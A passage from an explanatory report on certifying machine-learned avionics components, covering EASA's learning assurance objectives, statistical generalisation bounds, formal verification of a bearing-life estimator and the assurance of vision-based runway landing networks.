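One ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. With d set to that number (the network's true VC dimension is probably higher), a million training samples and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the gap to about 0.26. The bound therefore allows a network that was wrong on 1 per cent of its training data to be wrong on 27 per cent of new data. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take about 1.6 billion training samples, compared with 18,400 test samples under Hoeffding's inequality.

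The difference arises because the theoretical bound has to hold for every model that training might have produced, while a test concerns one finished model. The same reasoning explains why engineers should not reuse a test set freely. For the margin of 0.01 to hold for all of 100 candidate models chosen in advance, they need about 41,500 samples instead of 18,400. If they redesign the model after seeing the results, that calculation no longer applies.

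EASA accepts that theoretical bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to use unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, LM-04 is in practice an objective about testing, because EASA points applicants to bounds calculated from test results. These bounds do not depend on the size of the model but require a large test set.

Researchers have proposed using norms, which measure the size of a network's weights, to predict how well it will generalise. Galibert and colleagues report in MLEAP that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them could choose the worse of two networks. They list misunderstanding generalisation bounds among the significant pitfalls in developing learned components.

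In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) show what an applicant might submit instead. They return to the weight estimator from the earlier work at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, and assume that the safety assessment assigns it level C. The estimator's average error must stay below 3 per cent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, or 90 kilograms for a three-tonne helicopter. They then require at least 99 per cent probability that the true average lies within 5 per cent of the measured one, which in effect makes the limit 3.15 per cent.

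This is much easier to achieve than a theoretical bound. If the spread of the errors is about as large as their average, roughly 2,650 independent samples would be enough. But the calculation relies on an approximation that works for large samples, and it covers only the average error. A single estimate could be off by much more, so an alerting system that uses the weight would need a separate limit on the worst case.

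### Error rates in the safety assessment

Conventional software receives an assurance level rather than a failure probability. But for learned components, EASA's LM-09 has the applicant measure the model's performance on the test set and feed the result back into the safety assessment. A learned component is expected to be wrong sometimes even if its developers made no mistakes, so the engineers of the surrounding system need to know how often.

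This seems sensible, but it makes the quality of the statistics more important. An error rate of 1 per cent per picture may be tolerable if the system compares many pictures and rejects outliers, but may be intolerable if the same glare spoils every picture during an approach. The test score alone does not show whether errors occur together.

### Stability and robustness

EASA uses "stability" to mean two things. Under LM-11, the applicant examines whether the training method produces similar models when a few data points are replaced or mislabelled, or when training starts from different random weights. Under LM-12, the applicant examines whether the finished model gives similar outputs when its inputs change slightly, for example through sensor noise.

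LM-12 is the objective most like a theorem, since EASA wants the verification to cover the whole ODD. But the evidence EASA describes is a collection of test cases, which should include normal conditions, edge cases (one rare or extreme condition) and corner cases (several such conditions together). As the three-neuron example showed, a fault can lie between test points however evenly an engineer spaces them.

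Under LM-13, robustness concerns adverse conditions such as snow and fog. The applicant should also test the model on inputs outside the training data's distribution and on adversarial inputs, which are designed to disrupt the model and are not derived from any requirement. EASA calls formal methods promising for this work but says they appear "limited to local evaluations", meaning checks around individual inputs.

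That was a fair description of image networks in 2024 and largely still is. It was too pessimistic about networks with few inputs, as the proofs for the ACAS Xu networks had already shown. The ForMuLA project also tried formal methods on a bearing-life estimator, which is far simpler than a camera network.

EASA also suggests using the same tools for the more modest purpose of finding better tests, so that the applicant does not have to defend a proof. An optimisation program can search for an input that causes the model to make an error, and the developers can add that input to the training data and retrain.

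Valot and colleagues write their stability and robustness requirements as formulas that must hold for every input. For stability, changing all 350 input values by the smallest amount the computer's number format can represent must alter the weight estimate by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. For robustness, no layer of the network may produce a number outside its specified range. They replaced some of the network's functions with ones that cut off values beyond a fixed limit, because the originals could produce numbers of any size.

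Precise requirements like these are well suited to proof, but they are narrower than EASA's objectives. The stability requirement concerns rounding, while LM-12 also covers sensor noise. The robustness requirement prevents numerical overflow, but meeting it does not show that the estimate is accurate in a strong gust. If an applicant proved "robustness", an authority would have to check that it was the kind the objective requires.

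### Testing the model against its requirements

LM-10 is the closest counterpart to requirements-based testing under DO-178C, and EASA recommends the same kind of test. The applicant also has to analyse whether the test cases cover every requirement on the trained model. EASA's suggested evidence for LM-10 does not include neuron coverage, which is reassuring because neuron coverage is a poor indicator of faults.

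Valot and colleagues specify statistical limits because nobody can state the correct weight in advance for every combination of speed, altitude and engine power. To connect the two standards, they propose treating the requirements on the learned constituent as the high-level requirements of DO-178C. They treat the trained weights as parameter data items, so engineers can retrain the network without changing the program that runs it.

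The engineers then have to show that the version on the aircraft still meets the requirements. EASA wants them to specify how far its outputs may differ from the trained model's, and to run the test set again on this converted version. If they remove neurons or store the weights with fewer digits after training, they should assess that change separately under LM-06.

Valot and colleagues previously allowed the program's outputs to differ slightly from the trained model's, and calculated how large the difference could be. They now require the outputs to be identical bit for bit, and they test the program on two avionics computers with different processors and compilers. This requirement makes the program harder to build, but it simplifies the argument because every test result for the trained model then applies to any computer that reproduces its arithmetic. Proofs would also apply if they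 took that arithmetic into account.

Under LM-03, EASA also asks applicants to state what credit they seek from the training software and hardware, and to qualify them accordingly. This resembles tool qualification for a compiler or a proof tool. EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur.

### What changed in June 2026

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit knowledge base and does not have to learn from examples.

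In reinforcement learning, a program practises in an environment and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Issue 02 described the method but postponed setting objectives for it. The method does not easily fit the earlier scheme, because the program generates much of its own experience and there may be no labelled data set to inspect. According to mefby's summary of the opening chapters, the first V of the new process therefore covers managing scenarios and knowledge as well as data.

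An applicant would then have to argue that the practice scenarios are complete and representative. That could be difficult, since the results of the ACAS X simulations depended a good deal on which set of encounters the simulator used.

The proposal also starts the classification one step lower, at Level 0, which EASA describes as AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or a link to a decision. For Level 3 applications with no human supervisor, mefby reports a proposal for an independent system to oversee the AI. That system would also need evidence that it works.

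Two other changes affect how much evidence an applicant needs. According to mefby, EASA would let systems run in "shadow operations" to collect data from real service. It would also recognise a net safety benefit by allowing an EASA governance board to lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The board could not lower the level for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a set minimum.

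The argument for lowering the assurance level is that a strict standard can keep a useful safety device out of the cockpit. But the applicant has to demonstrate the benefit first, and the lower level reduces the evidence that the device works as claimed. Shadow operations might help, since engineers could compare the system's outputs with the crew's actions while the system had no effect on the flight.

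EASA's general position on proof does not seem to have changed. According to mefby, the agency holds that a learning system has too many possible inputs to verify exhaustively, and that applicants should aim to limit and manage the uncertainty. That is true of a system that processes camera images, but a small network whose inputs are rounded to a grid can be verified exhaustively, as the safety nets for collision avoidance showed.

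### From concept paper to regulation

EASA is developing binding requirements under rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* lists the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, under 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with guidance and acceptable means of compliance. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data).

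The proposal responds to the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. EASA links it to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that those requirements apply to aviation through EASA's own rules. An aircraft manufacturer should therefore have to meet one set of aviation requirements rather than two competing sets, although EASA still has to keep its rules consistent with the Act.

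Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to separate areas of aviation. In its terms of reference for the task, EASA lists regulations on pilot licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications. Until those changes arrive, an applicant must agree with EASA on the evidence for each project.

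ED-324, the industry standard that should supply much of the missing detail, is also unfinished. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that it was still a draft in October 2026 and was due to be published on 31 December.

### No learned items at levels A and B

In Issue 02, EASA says it will at first accept supervised learning only where the constituent contains no item more critical than level C, the level associated with major failure conditions. The limit for unsupervised learning is level D, partly because its generalisation bounds are even less mature.

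EASA gives two reasons for the limit. It has little experience of the objectives in operation, and it does not yet know what evidence would be good enough for some of the hardest ones at the highest levels. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes assign an item a lower level when an independent item guards against its errors. EASA does not allow this for items inside a learned constituent, so designers cannot use it to get around the limit.

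The net safety benefit in Proposed Issue 03 might relax this restriction. A learned component could qualify for an application that would otherwise need level B if the limit stayed at level C and EASA granted a one-step reduction. It is hard to predict whether EASA would do so.

Industry complains mainly about cost and missing detail. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports concern that complying with the November 2025 proposal could require significant investment and slow development. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) observes that EASA sets objectives without regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. A company could therefore spend years collecting data and still not know whether the agency will consider it complete. Some companies may decide that the expense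 is not worthwhile for a product limited to level C.

Christensen and colleagues, who favour proof, argue that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can establish correct behaviour across a large input space. They are right if "the whole ODD" in LM-12 means every input in it. But EASA expects test cases as evidence for that objective, so the phrase probably means a well-chosen sample. Testing on such a sample may be adequate for a level C advisory system whose mistakes a pilot can notice, but it would be hard to defend at level A.

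Both complaints affect the case for the exclusion, though neither is aimed specifically at it. EASA's stated reason for the exclusion is the lack of suitable evidence for the hardest objectives. This makes the exclusion easiest to justify for a camera network, where that evidence is lacking. The reason hardly applies to a small network with a safety net, whose developers can check the network against an approved table at every rounded input, yet Issue 02 makes no exception for this case.

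The exclusion also limits how quickly EASA can learn. The agency has promised to revisit it after gaining experience with learned components, but the exclusion restricts that experience to products at level C and below. A good service record there would show that the process is workable and that the components perform acceptably in ordinary use, but it would show much less about the very rare failures that matter at levels A and B.

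## Formal methods tried on a bearing-life estimator

Proof is one possible source of the evidence that EASA still lacks at levels A and B. In April 2023, the agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a joint report on where proof could fit among the learning assurance objectives. They tried formal methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last.

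EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the report, concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle larger problems. It recommends no particular tool. Collins had a commercial interest in the result. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists among the company's goals getting formal methods proposed as an "anticipated means of compliance" and positioning Collins as a technology leader.

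### The estimator

Remaining useful life is the time until a part needs replacing. The estimator takes a time window of readings from sensors that monitor the bearing and outputs its remaining useful life as a single number. The estimator is a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at each point along the time series to detect recurring patterns.

Collins released three versions for public testing. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), they have between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network, and the test problems allow between 2 and 200 of the networks' inputs to vary.

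Maintenance staff would use the estimates on the ground, so an error has no immediate effect on a flight. If the estimate is too low, the airline replaces a good bearing. If it is too high, a scheduled inspection may still catch the worn bearing. But Collins suggests that airlines could use such estimates to space inspections further apart or drop some, which would remove the safeguard that makes an overestimate tolerable. It also suggests showing pilots the condition of components during flight. The same network would need much stronger evidence for either use.

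### Requirements as formulas

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turned requirements such as stability and monotonicity into formal properties that a verifier can check. The public test problems contain three kinds. In simplified form, with f(x) as the estimate for a window of readings x:

- Local stability: small changes to the readings must not change the estimate much. If each chosen reading stays within δ of its value in x, giving a new window x′, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.
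- Local monotonicity: more wear must not raise the estimate. If the readings that indicate wear rise by up to s and the others stay the same, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).
- Intended behaviour: if every reading lies in a stated range, then the estimate lies between stated limits L and U.

The competition calls the first property robustness. Cofer uses that word for behaviour near the edge of the ODD, which is similar to what the abnormal-input tests in DO-178C check. An engineer can also apply the stability formula to this behaviour by choosing an x near the edge.

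Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, combines the upper and lower limits of a stability property into one number:

g(x′) = max(f(x′) − u, l − f(x′)).

Suppose the estimate is 100 hours and may vary between l = 90 and u = 110. A nearby input that gives 107 hours has g = max(−3, −17) = −3, which is acceptable. One that gives 113 hours has g = 3, which is a violation. The verifier has to show that g is never above zero in the region.

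The local version of monotonicity compares each worse window only with the original one. If the estimate is 100 hours for the original, 90 with a little more wear and 95 with more wear still, the property holds, even though the estimate rises from the second window to the third. To rule this out, a verifier has to compare any two windows, which requires two copies of the network, as global robustness does. The verification competition's original file format could not express properties that need two copies, but Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, released in 2026, was designed to remove this restriction.

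Even if the network were fully monotone in the readings, its estimate could still rise over time. A bearing does not repair itself, but its vibration may fall when it carries a lighter load, and the network may then output a longer life.

### Bounds first, then a search

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) checks such properties around the points of the test data set, because proving them for every possible window was too hard. It uses an existing verifier and a two-step method. In the two-step method, abstract interpretation first calculates safe limits on the estimate over a whole region, and falsification then runs the network on many inputs in search of a violation.

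A toy estimator with one wear reading, w, shows how the steps work together. Its result is in days:

f(w) = 100 − 10 ReLU(w − 2) + 4 ReLU(w − 6).

At w = 6 the estimate is 60 days. It must stay between 48 and 72 days for every reading within δ of 6.

| δ | Limits from simple abstract interpretation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 to 67 | Proved |
| 1 | 50 to 74 | Undecided, and the search finds no violation |
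| 2 | 40 to 88 | Violated, since f(4) = 80 |

The requirement in the second row is true, because the estimate actually varies only from 54 to 70. The calculated limits are too wide because the analysis treats the two ReLU terms as if they could take their extreme values independently. Splitting the range at 6 gives limits of 60 to 70 on one side and 50 to 64 on the other, which completes the proof.

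Splitting takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of one reading produces two pieces, but halving the ranges of 16 readings produces 65,536. Good verifiers split more selectively, but wider ranges and larger networks still leave more cases to resolve.

Monotonicity is harder to prove with this simple analysis than stability, because it leaves no margin for overestimation. For readings from 6 to 6 + h, the calculated upper limit is 60 + 4h. This exceeds 60, the estimate at 6, however small h is, so splitting the range further cannot prove that the estimate never rises. A better tool accounts for both terms depending on the same w and simplifies the formula to 96 − 6w, which falls as w grows.

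### More violations than proofs

Kirov and colleagues report that their results confirm the approach is applicable. Six tools attempted the Collins problems in the 2022 competition, which provides an outside comparison. The stability problems allowed changes of 5 to 40 per cent in 2 to 16 inputs, and the monotonicity problems allowed shifts of 5 to 20 per cent.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Penalties |
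|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 16 | 45 | 0 |
| MN-BaB | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 15 | 45 | 1 |
| VeriNet | 16 | 43 | 0 |
| PeregriNN | 14 | 42 | 0 |
| Cgdtest | 1 | 42 | 15 |

The best tool settled 61 problems, so verifiers could already handle networks with thousands of neurons when the regions were small enough or a violation was easy to find. Nearly three quarters of the settled properties were false, but these violations are not necessarily faults. If 16 readings each change by 40 per cent, the bearing's condition may well have changed, and a good estimator should then change its answer. To identify the faults, a maintenance engineer would have to decide which changes count as noise.

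The competition also produced a wrong proof. On one property, Cgdtest reported that no violation existed and α,β-CROWN reported that one did. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN because it had not saved its counterexample. After the scoring, its team supplied the counterexample, which showed that Cgdtest was wrong. An authority that received only Cgdtest's result would have had no reason to doubt it.

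The Collins networks were still among the competition's benchmarks in 2026, with the same three kinds of property.

### Between the test points

EASA wants a trained model to be stable over the whole ODD, but a set of local proofs covers only part of it. Readings that a proof does not vary stay fixed at their values in the test data. If each proof lets a reading vary by 5 per cent of its full range in either direction, a hundred well-placed regions could cover every combination of two readings, but 16 readings would need 10¹⁶ regions.

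That number exaggerates the problem, because successive readings are related and most of those combinations would never occur in a real bearing. An applicant could instead treat the local proofs as a sample. If the property holds around all of 300 independently chosen test points, there is 95 per cent confidence that it holds around at least 99 per cent of points drawn in the same way. This is better evidence than 300 ordinary tests, because each result covers a neighbourhood rather than a single point. But the claim is statistical and depends on how the points are chosen. A sample of 300 overlapping windows from a handful of bearings would not support it, because the windows are not independent.

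Kirov and colleagues call their test points representative, but they leave to future work both the evidence for using only those points and mathematical bounds on the error this introduces. Supplying them is the main step still missing for certification.

A global stability property would remove the sampling question. It would also suit this estimator better than ACAS Xu, where the advisory has to change abruptly somewhere. A life estimate can vary smoothly everywhere, so a single limit on its rate of change is at least a reasonable requirement. However, a global check is computationally difficult, since for the largest Collins network it would involve two copies of the network, each with 28,000 neurons. Christensen and colleagues say that solvers such as Reluplex need so much computation that in practice they can check only bounded local regions.

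Properties of the third kind state limits for a range of inputs and do not depend on test points. Cofer gives an example from a Collins study of a Boeing collision avoidance network. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. An engineer can compare such statements directly with the system's purpose. Equally useful properties are harder to write for a long window of bearing readings, because someone has to know what life to expect throughout the chosen range.

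### Monotonicity by design

Designers can also choose a model whose structure makes it monotone, which avoids checking the property point by point. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes such an estimator for jet engines, which applies 333 rules to 13 numbers. Its damage estimate is monotone as long as the model adds up its damage values in a prescribed way. The developers ran no solver and make no certification claim. They argue only that a solver could prove the property for a model of this type, but not for an unconstrained network with a million parameters.

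This seems a better way to meet a monotonicity requirement than training an ordinary network and hoping that the proof succeeds, though it may reduce accuracy somewhat. Lemmens and colleagues, who study bearings, report both advantages and limitations of forcing predictions to obey constraints. Ducoffe lists monotonicity in some of the inputs as a requirement for surrogate models, which are networks that imitate a slower physical model. The direction of the relationship in these models often follows from the physics. For example, a heavier aeroplane needs a longer distance to brake.

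### Where proof fits among the objectives

According to Cofer's outline, ForMuLA used statistics to check data quality and formal methods to check stability, robustness and monotonicity. The table extends that division to the other objectives that EASA's concept paper sets for a trained model.

| Objective | What a proof could contribute | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, data quality | Nothing directly | Statistics and expert review |
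| LM-04 and LM-14, generalisation | An error bound, if a reference model exists | Statistics on independent data |
| LM-09, accuracy | Nothing without known answers | Test set |
| LM-10, requirements | Monotonicity and limits on the estimate | Tests of the remaining requirements |
| LM-11, stability of training | Little, since the proof covers one finished network | Retraining and comparison |
| LM-12, stability of the model | Proofs around chosen points | An argument that the points are sufficient |
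| LM-13, robustness | Proofs near the edge of the ODD | Tests in adverse conditions |

The most important limitation is that these proofs do not establish accuracy. An estimator that always answers "500 hours" would pass every proof of stability and monotonicity, because its estimate never changes, but it would be useless. Limits on the estimate for healthy and badly worn bearings would rule it out, but a network could satisfy those limits and still be wrong by hundreds of hours for bearings in between.

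Collins has since worked on this gap. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a way to bound a network's error on unseen inputs with a mathematical guarantee instead of a statistical confidence level. Such a guarantee requires a reference to compare the network with, but a bearing's actual life is known only if it has been run until it wore out.

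EASA says the project identified some formal approaches as efficient means of compliance, but Issue 02, published the following year, still relies mainly on test cases.

Cofer proposes two ways to begin certifying learned components. At level D, an authority could treat the network as a black box and rely mostly on tests, with some information about its data and design. A network with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs could reach level A if the applicant justified the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematics or extremely dense testing. The bearing estimator doesn't fit either proposal well. In its ground role it might not need proofs at all, and with up to 200 varying inputs it is probably too complicated for the second proposal.

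## Vision-based landing: when the requirement cannot be written as a formula

An engineer who cannot predict exactly how long a bearing will last can still write a formula requiring that more wear not lengthen its life. Writing a formula for detecting a runway in camera images is much harder, because nobody can state where the runway is in every possible image.

The inputs are also hard to specify. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, but a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like static. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out that the pictures a camera could actually take over Switzerland fill only a small part of this space, and that this part is difficult to describe. A solver can't search a set without a precise definition of it, so most of the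 evidence has to come from test pictures.

### Daedalean's landing and traffic networks

Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops automatic flight software, studied this problem with EASA in two joint projects. The first, which EASA credits with the W-shaped process, ended in 2020 and used a landing network as its example. The second, which EASA (2021) announced a year later, used a network that detects other aircraft. Daedalean also flight-tested its landing system with the FAA. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe that system in detail in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. They worked for Daedalean, which had a product to promote, but they are frank about the system's failures.

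The landing system works in four steps:

1. A camera takes six pictures per second. One network finds the runway, and the software cuts out a small picture around it.
2. A second network describes the runway's outline with six numbers, such as the angle between its two sides.
3. A conventional formula combines these numbers with the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude.
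4. A Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements, combines the result with earlier estimates and a simple model of how the aircraft moves.

The traffic system draws a box around each aircraft it finds, and a conventional tracker links the boxes across frames. In one example, a helicopter takes up one pixel of a 12-megapixel image.

Both designs use networks only for single images and conventional software for everything that depends on time. This makes the safety analysis easier. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) explains that the parameters of a Kalman filter, for instance, come from physics or requirements.

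FAA staff watched the landing system fly eighteen approaches in Florida in March 2021. It worked well on most of them, including some to a runway that was not in its training data. It also failed in several ways:

- It lost the runway for a few seconds during sharp turns, because the prototype computer was too slow.
- On two approaches, a parallel runway came into view first. The system recognised that its estimates were too uncertain and gave no guidance.
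- Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.
- It slightly underestimated distance and altitude at one runway because the width in the database was wrong.
- In the evening, it failed to find a runway that the FAA pilots could still see, although this was outside its intended conditions.

The flights helped find such problems but were far too few to measure a small failure rate. Even eighteen perfect approaches could not have ruled out a failure rate of 15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

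### From one picture to a whole approach

The required evidence depends on what the aircraft does with the output. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the landing guidance level C if it advises a pilot and level A if the aircraft lands itself. For the traffic system, Cima and colleagues rate an unannounced failure while another aircraft is on a collision course as hazardous if there is a pilot and catastrophic if there is none. A hazardous failure normally calls for level B, so even the advisory version could exceed EASA's current limit of level C for learned components.

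To estimate landing errors from picture errors, Balduzzi and colleagues first use a generalisation bound to estimate how large the network's errors are on pictures it was not trained on. They then simulate an approach. At each moment they calculate the six correct numbers, add random errors of the estimated size, run the formula and the filter, and compare the resulting position with the true one. The simulation needs no pictures, so an engineer can easily repeat it for thousands of approaches. They show two examples, and in both the Kalman filter removed the large outliers.

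The first step is the weakest. The team calculated its bound by assuming that a test on a million pictures would find the same errors as its validation data, which it called optimistic. Collecting that many pictures would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks. The network's errors were also consistently biased on one runway, probably for lack of training data, and the team left that runway out. That is reasonable in an illustration, but a certifier would want to know about that runway in particular.

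### When one bad frame follows another

The tracker drops a runway only after a set number of consecutive misses, so an isolated miss does no harm. Suppose the network misses the runway in 10 per cent of frames, and the system tracks it for five minutes, or 1,800 frames. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that, if the misses are independent, the probability of dropping the runway is 0.016 with a limit of five consecutive misses and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ with a limit of ten.

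Now let q be the chance that a miss is followed by another miss. A spell of misses ends when the network finds the runway again, which happens in 0.1 × (1 − q) of frames, and spells must begin as often as they end. A spell lasts for at least ten frames with probability q⁹. The expected number of such spells is therefore

1,800 × 0.1 × (1 − q) × q⁹.

If misses are independent, q is 0.1 and the result is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, as above. If q is 0.5, the result is 0.18, which means about a 16 per cent chance of losing the runway at least once. The network misses 10 per cent of frames in both cases, so its test score is the same.

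| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Runway lost, limit of 5 misses | Runway lost, limit of 10 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.6% | 0.000016% |
| 30% | 64% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 16% |

Even the last row assumes a fairly mild correlation, lasting less than half a second. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors in the six runway numbers stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. They did not report the same measurement for missed runways, but those are unlikely to be independent. They acknowledge that a complete assessment would have to account for correlation.

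Correlation also weakens the rest of the argument. With errors correlated over 18 frames, a million consecutive pictures provide only as much evidence as about 55,000 independent ones. Averaging 36 frames would reduce these correlated errors by a factor of less than two, compared with six for independent errors.

Cima and colleagues distinguish two causes of error. Sometimes a network fails because of the exact pixel values in a frame. Changing one pixel would correct the error, so the next frame is probably fine. At other times the network has had too little training for the conditions, or the conditions are hard, and it keeps failing until they change. A filter handles the first kind of error well and the second badly. Five random false detections in a row, each with a probability of 1 per cent, would occur once in ten billion tries, but a river that looks like a runway will look like one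 in all five frames. The false detections in the Florida flights were mostly of this persistent kind. Daedalean's traffic network similarly tended to mistake traffic cones for helicopters.

A newer landing network also estimates the uncertainty of its output for each image. According to *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), this matters because a Kalman filter assumes random noise of known variance. An accurate uncertainty estimate supplies that variance, but it doesn't make successive errors independent.

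Adding cameras raises the same issue. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) proposes three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, for a hypothetical level A system that lines an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. If each camera's network failed independently on 1 per cent of pictures, all three would fail together on one in a million. But low sun or a wet runway could easily affect all three at once, which would make joint failures more common than that.

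### How much of the operating range the data covers

Since errors cluster in particular conditions, engineers need to know which conditions their data includes. Balduzzi and colleagues divided three measures of the aircraft's position into ten intervals each, which gives 1,000 boxes. Their training and validation images covered about 700 of them. Most of the empty boxes describe positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from far to one side. The data also lacked desert backgrounds and very wide runways, and contained too little bad weather. The team concluded that the data was not complete enough.

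A more systematic method comes from the German Aerospace Center. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* applies it to VerticalCAS, the open-source collision avoidance system, whose ODD has only five dimensions.

| Dimension | Intervals | Intervals kept |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 100 | 100 |
| Ownship's vertical speed | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | 32 | 1 |
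| Time to closest approach | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 | 1 |
| Total boxes | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The team then removed boxes in which the aircraft could not meet in the time left or were already moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416. Nearly two million recorded states from earlier simulations fell into 2,001 of these, or 2.6 per cent. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The method also lists the empty boxes, so engineers know what to test next.

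The list is probably the most useful result, because some of the reductions are hard to accept. Most of the reduction comes from treating the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical speed as single intervals. But the previous advisory determines which VerticalCAS network runs, and the safety of similar networks depended on it. Removing cases where the aircraft are moving apart is also risky, since a bad advisory can turn them back towards each other.

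The method would be harder to apply to cameras because it needs quantities that can be put in order, such as brightness or distance, and types of background can't be. A box also counts as covered once it contains a single data point, even if the network gave the wrong answer there, so one foggy picture would cover a box without showing that the system works in fog.

### Looking inside a landing network

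Coverage describes the data, not what the network learned from it. Valentin and colleagues examined a network that marks the four corners of a runway. The network divides each picture into 256 patches and calculates 384 numbers for each patch. Individually these numbers mean little, so the team used a standard algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns in them, called atoms. Combining eight atoms is usually enough to closely reproduce the numbers for a patch.

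The pictures came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite-image services. An atom that is active about equally often in all four sources probably represents something in the scene, such as a runway marking, while one that is active mainly in one source probably represents that source's colours or textures. The team called the more evenly active half of the atoms contentful and the other half stylistic, and found that the contentful half accounted for 82 per cent of the atoms' contribution to the network's answers.

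This is encouraging, and a certifier can look at the patches that activate each atom and judge whether the label makes sense. But the team also trained a network of the same design without the general image training the first had received. It scored 80 per cent, statistically the same as the first, although its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. The measure therefore did not distinguish the better network from the worse one. The difference matters because an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres.

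The team also built a monitor that rejects a picture if too few of the expected atoms are active. It uses only 34 of the 512 atoms. Given one picture with a runway and one without, it ranks them correctly 96 per cent of the time. The pictures without a runway were cut from other parts of the same images, so this is probably an easier test than a runway half hidden by fog, or a river with two bridges.

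The labels also depend on the four sources being different enough. If they all show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies will count as contentful. Valentin and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which atoms should be contentful for a given task. This would give a certifier a requirement to check instead of an explanation written afterwards.

### What a solver can still prove

A solver can prove that a stated change to a picture does not alter the answer much. Brightness is a convenient case because it affects every pixel but adds only one unknown. Suppose a neuron detects the edge of a runway by calculating

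ReLU(r − g − 30),

where r is the brightness of a runway pixel and g that of the grass beside it, on a scale from 0 to 255. With r = 110 and g = 50, the result is 30. If the whole picture becomes brighter or darker by the same amount, r − g is still 60 and the result does not change, at least until one of the pixels reaches the end of the scale. A solver can prove this for every value in between.

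Fog reduces the contrast instead. If it halves the difference between r and g, the neuron outputs zero and the edge disappears. The proof about brightness is still correct, but it does not apply to fog. It also covers only one picture. If the network marked the wrong runway in that picture, the proof shows that the network will keep marking the wrong runway as the brightness changes.

Another approach is to replace the camera with a second network that generates pictures. A group at Stanford University did this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates from a camera picture how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline and which way it is pointing. The group used simulator pictures to train a generator that takes the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers for other variation in the scene. The generator and TaxiNet together form a single network with four inputs instead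 of pixels, which a solver can handle much as it handles ACAS Xu. The requirement also becomes easy to write, because the correct offset and heading are now inputs.

The group proved that TaxiNet would keep a simulated aircraft on the runway if the generator could produce every picture the network received. This result is much stronger than one about a single picture's brightness, and it covers the aircraft's motion over time. But the condition is demanding, because two numbers cannot represent every shadow, skid mark and patch of snow, and a real camera may deliver pictures that the generator never would. Test data are again needed to judge whether the generator is good enough. An engineer can also build a generator from the geometry of the camera and the runway instead of training it, which makes it easier to justify but produces even simpler pictures.

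### A monitor and a brake

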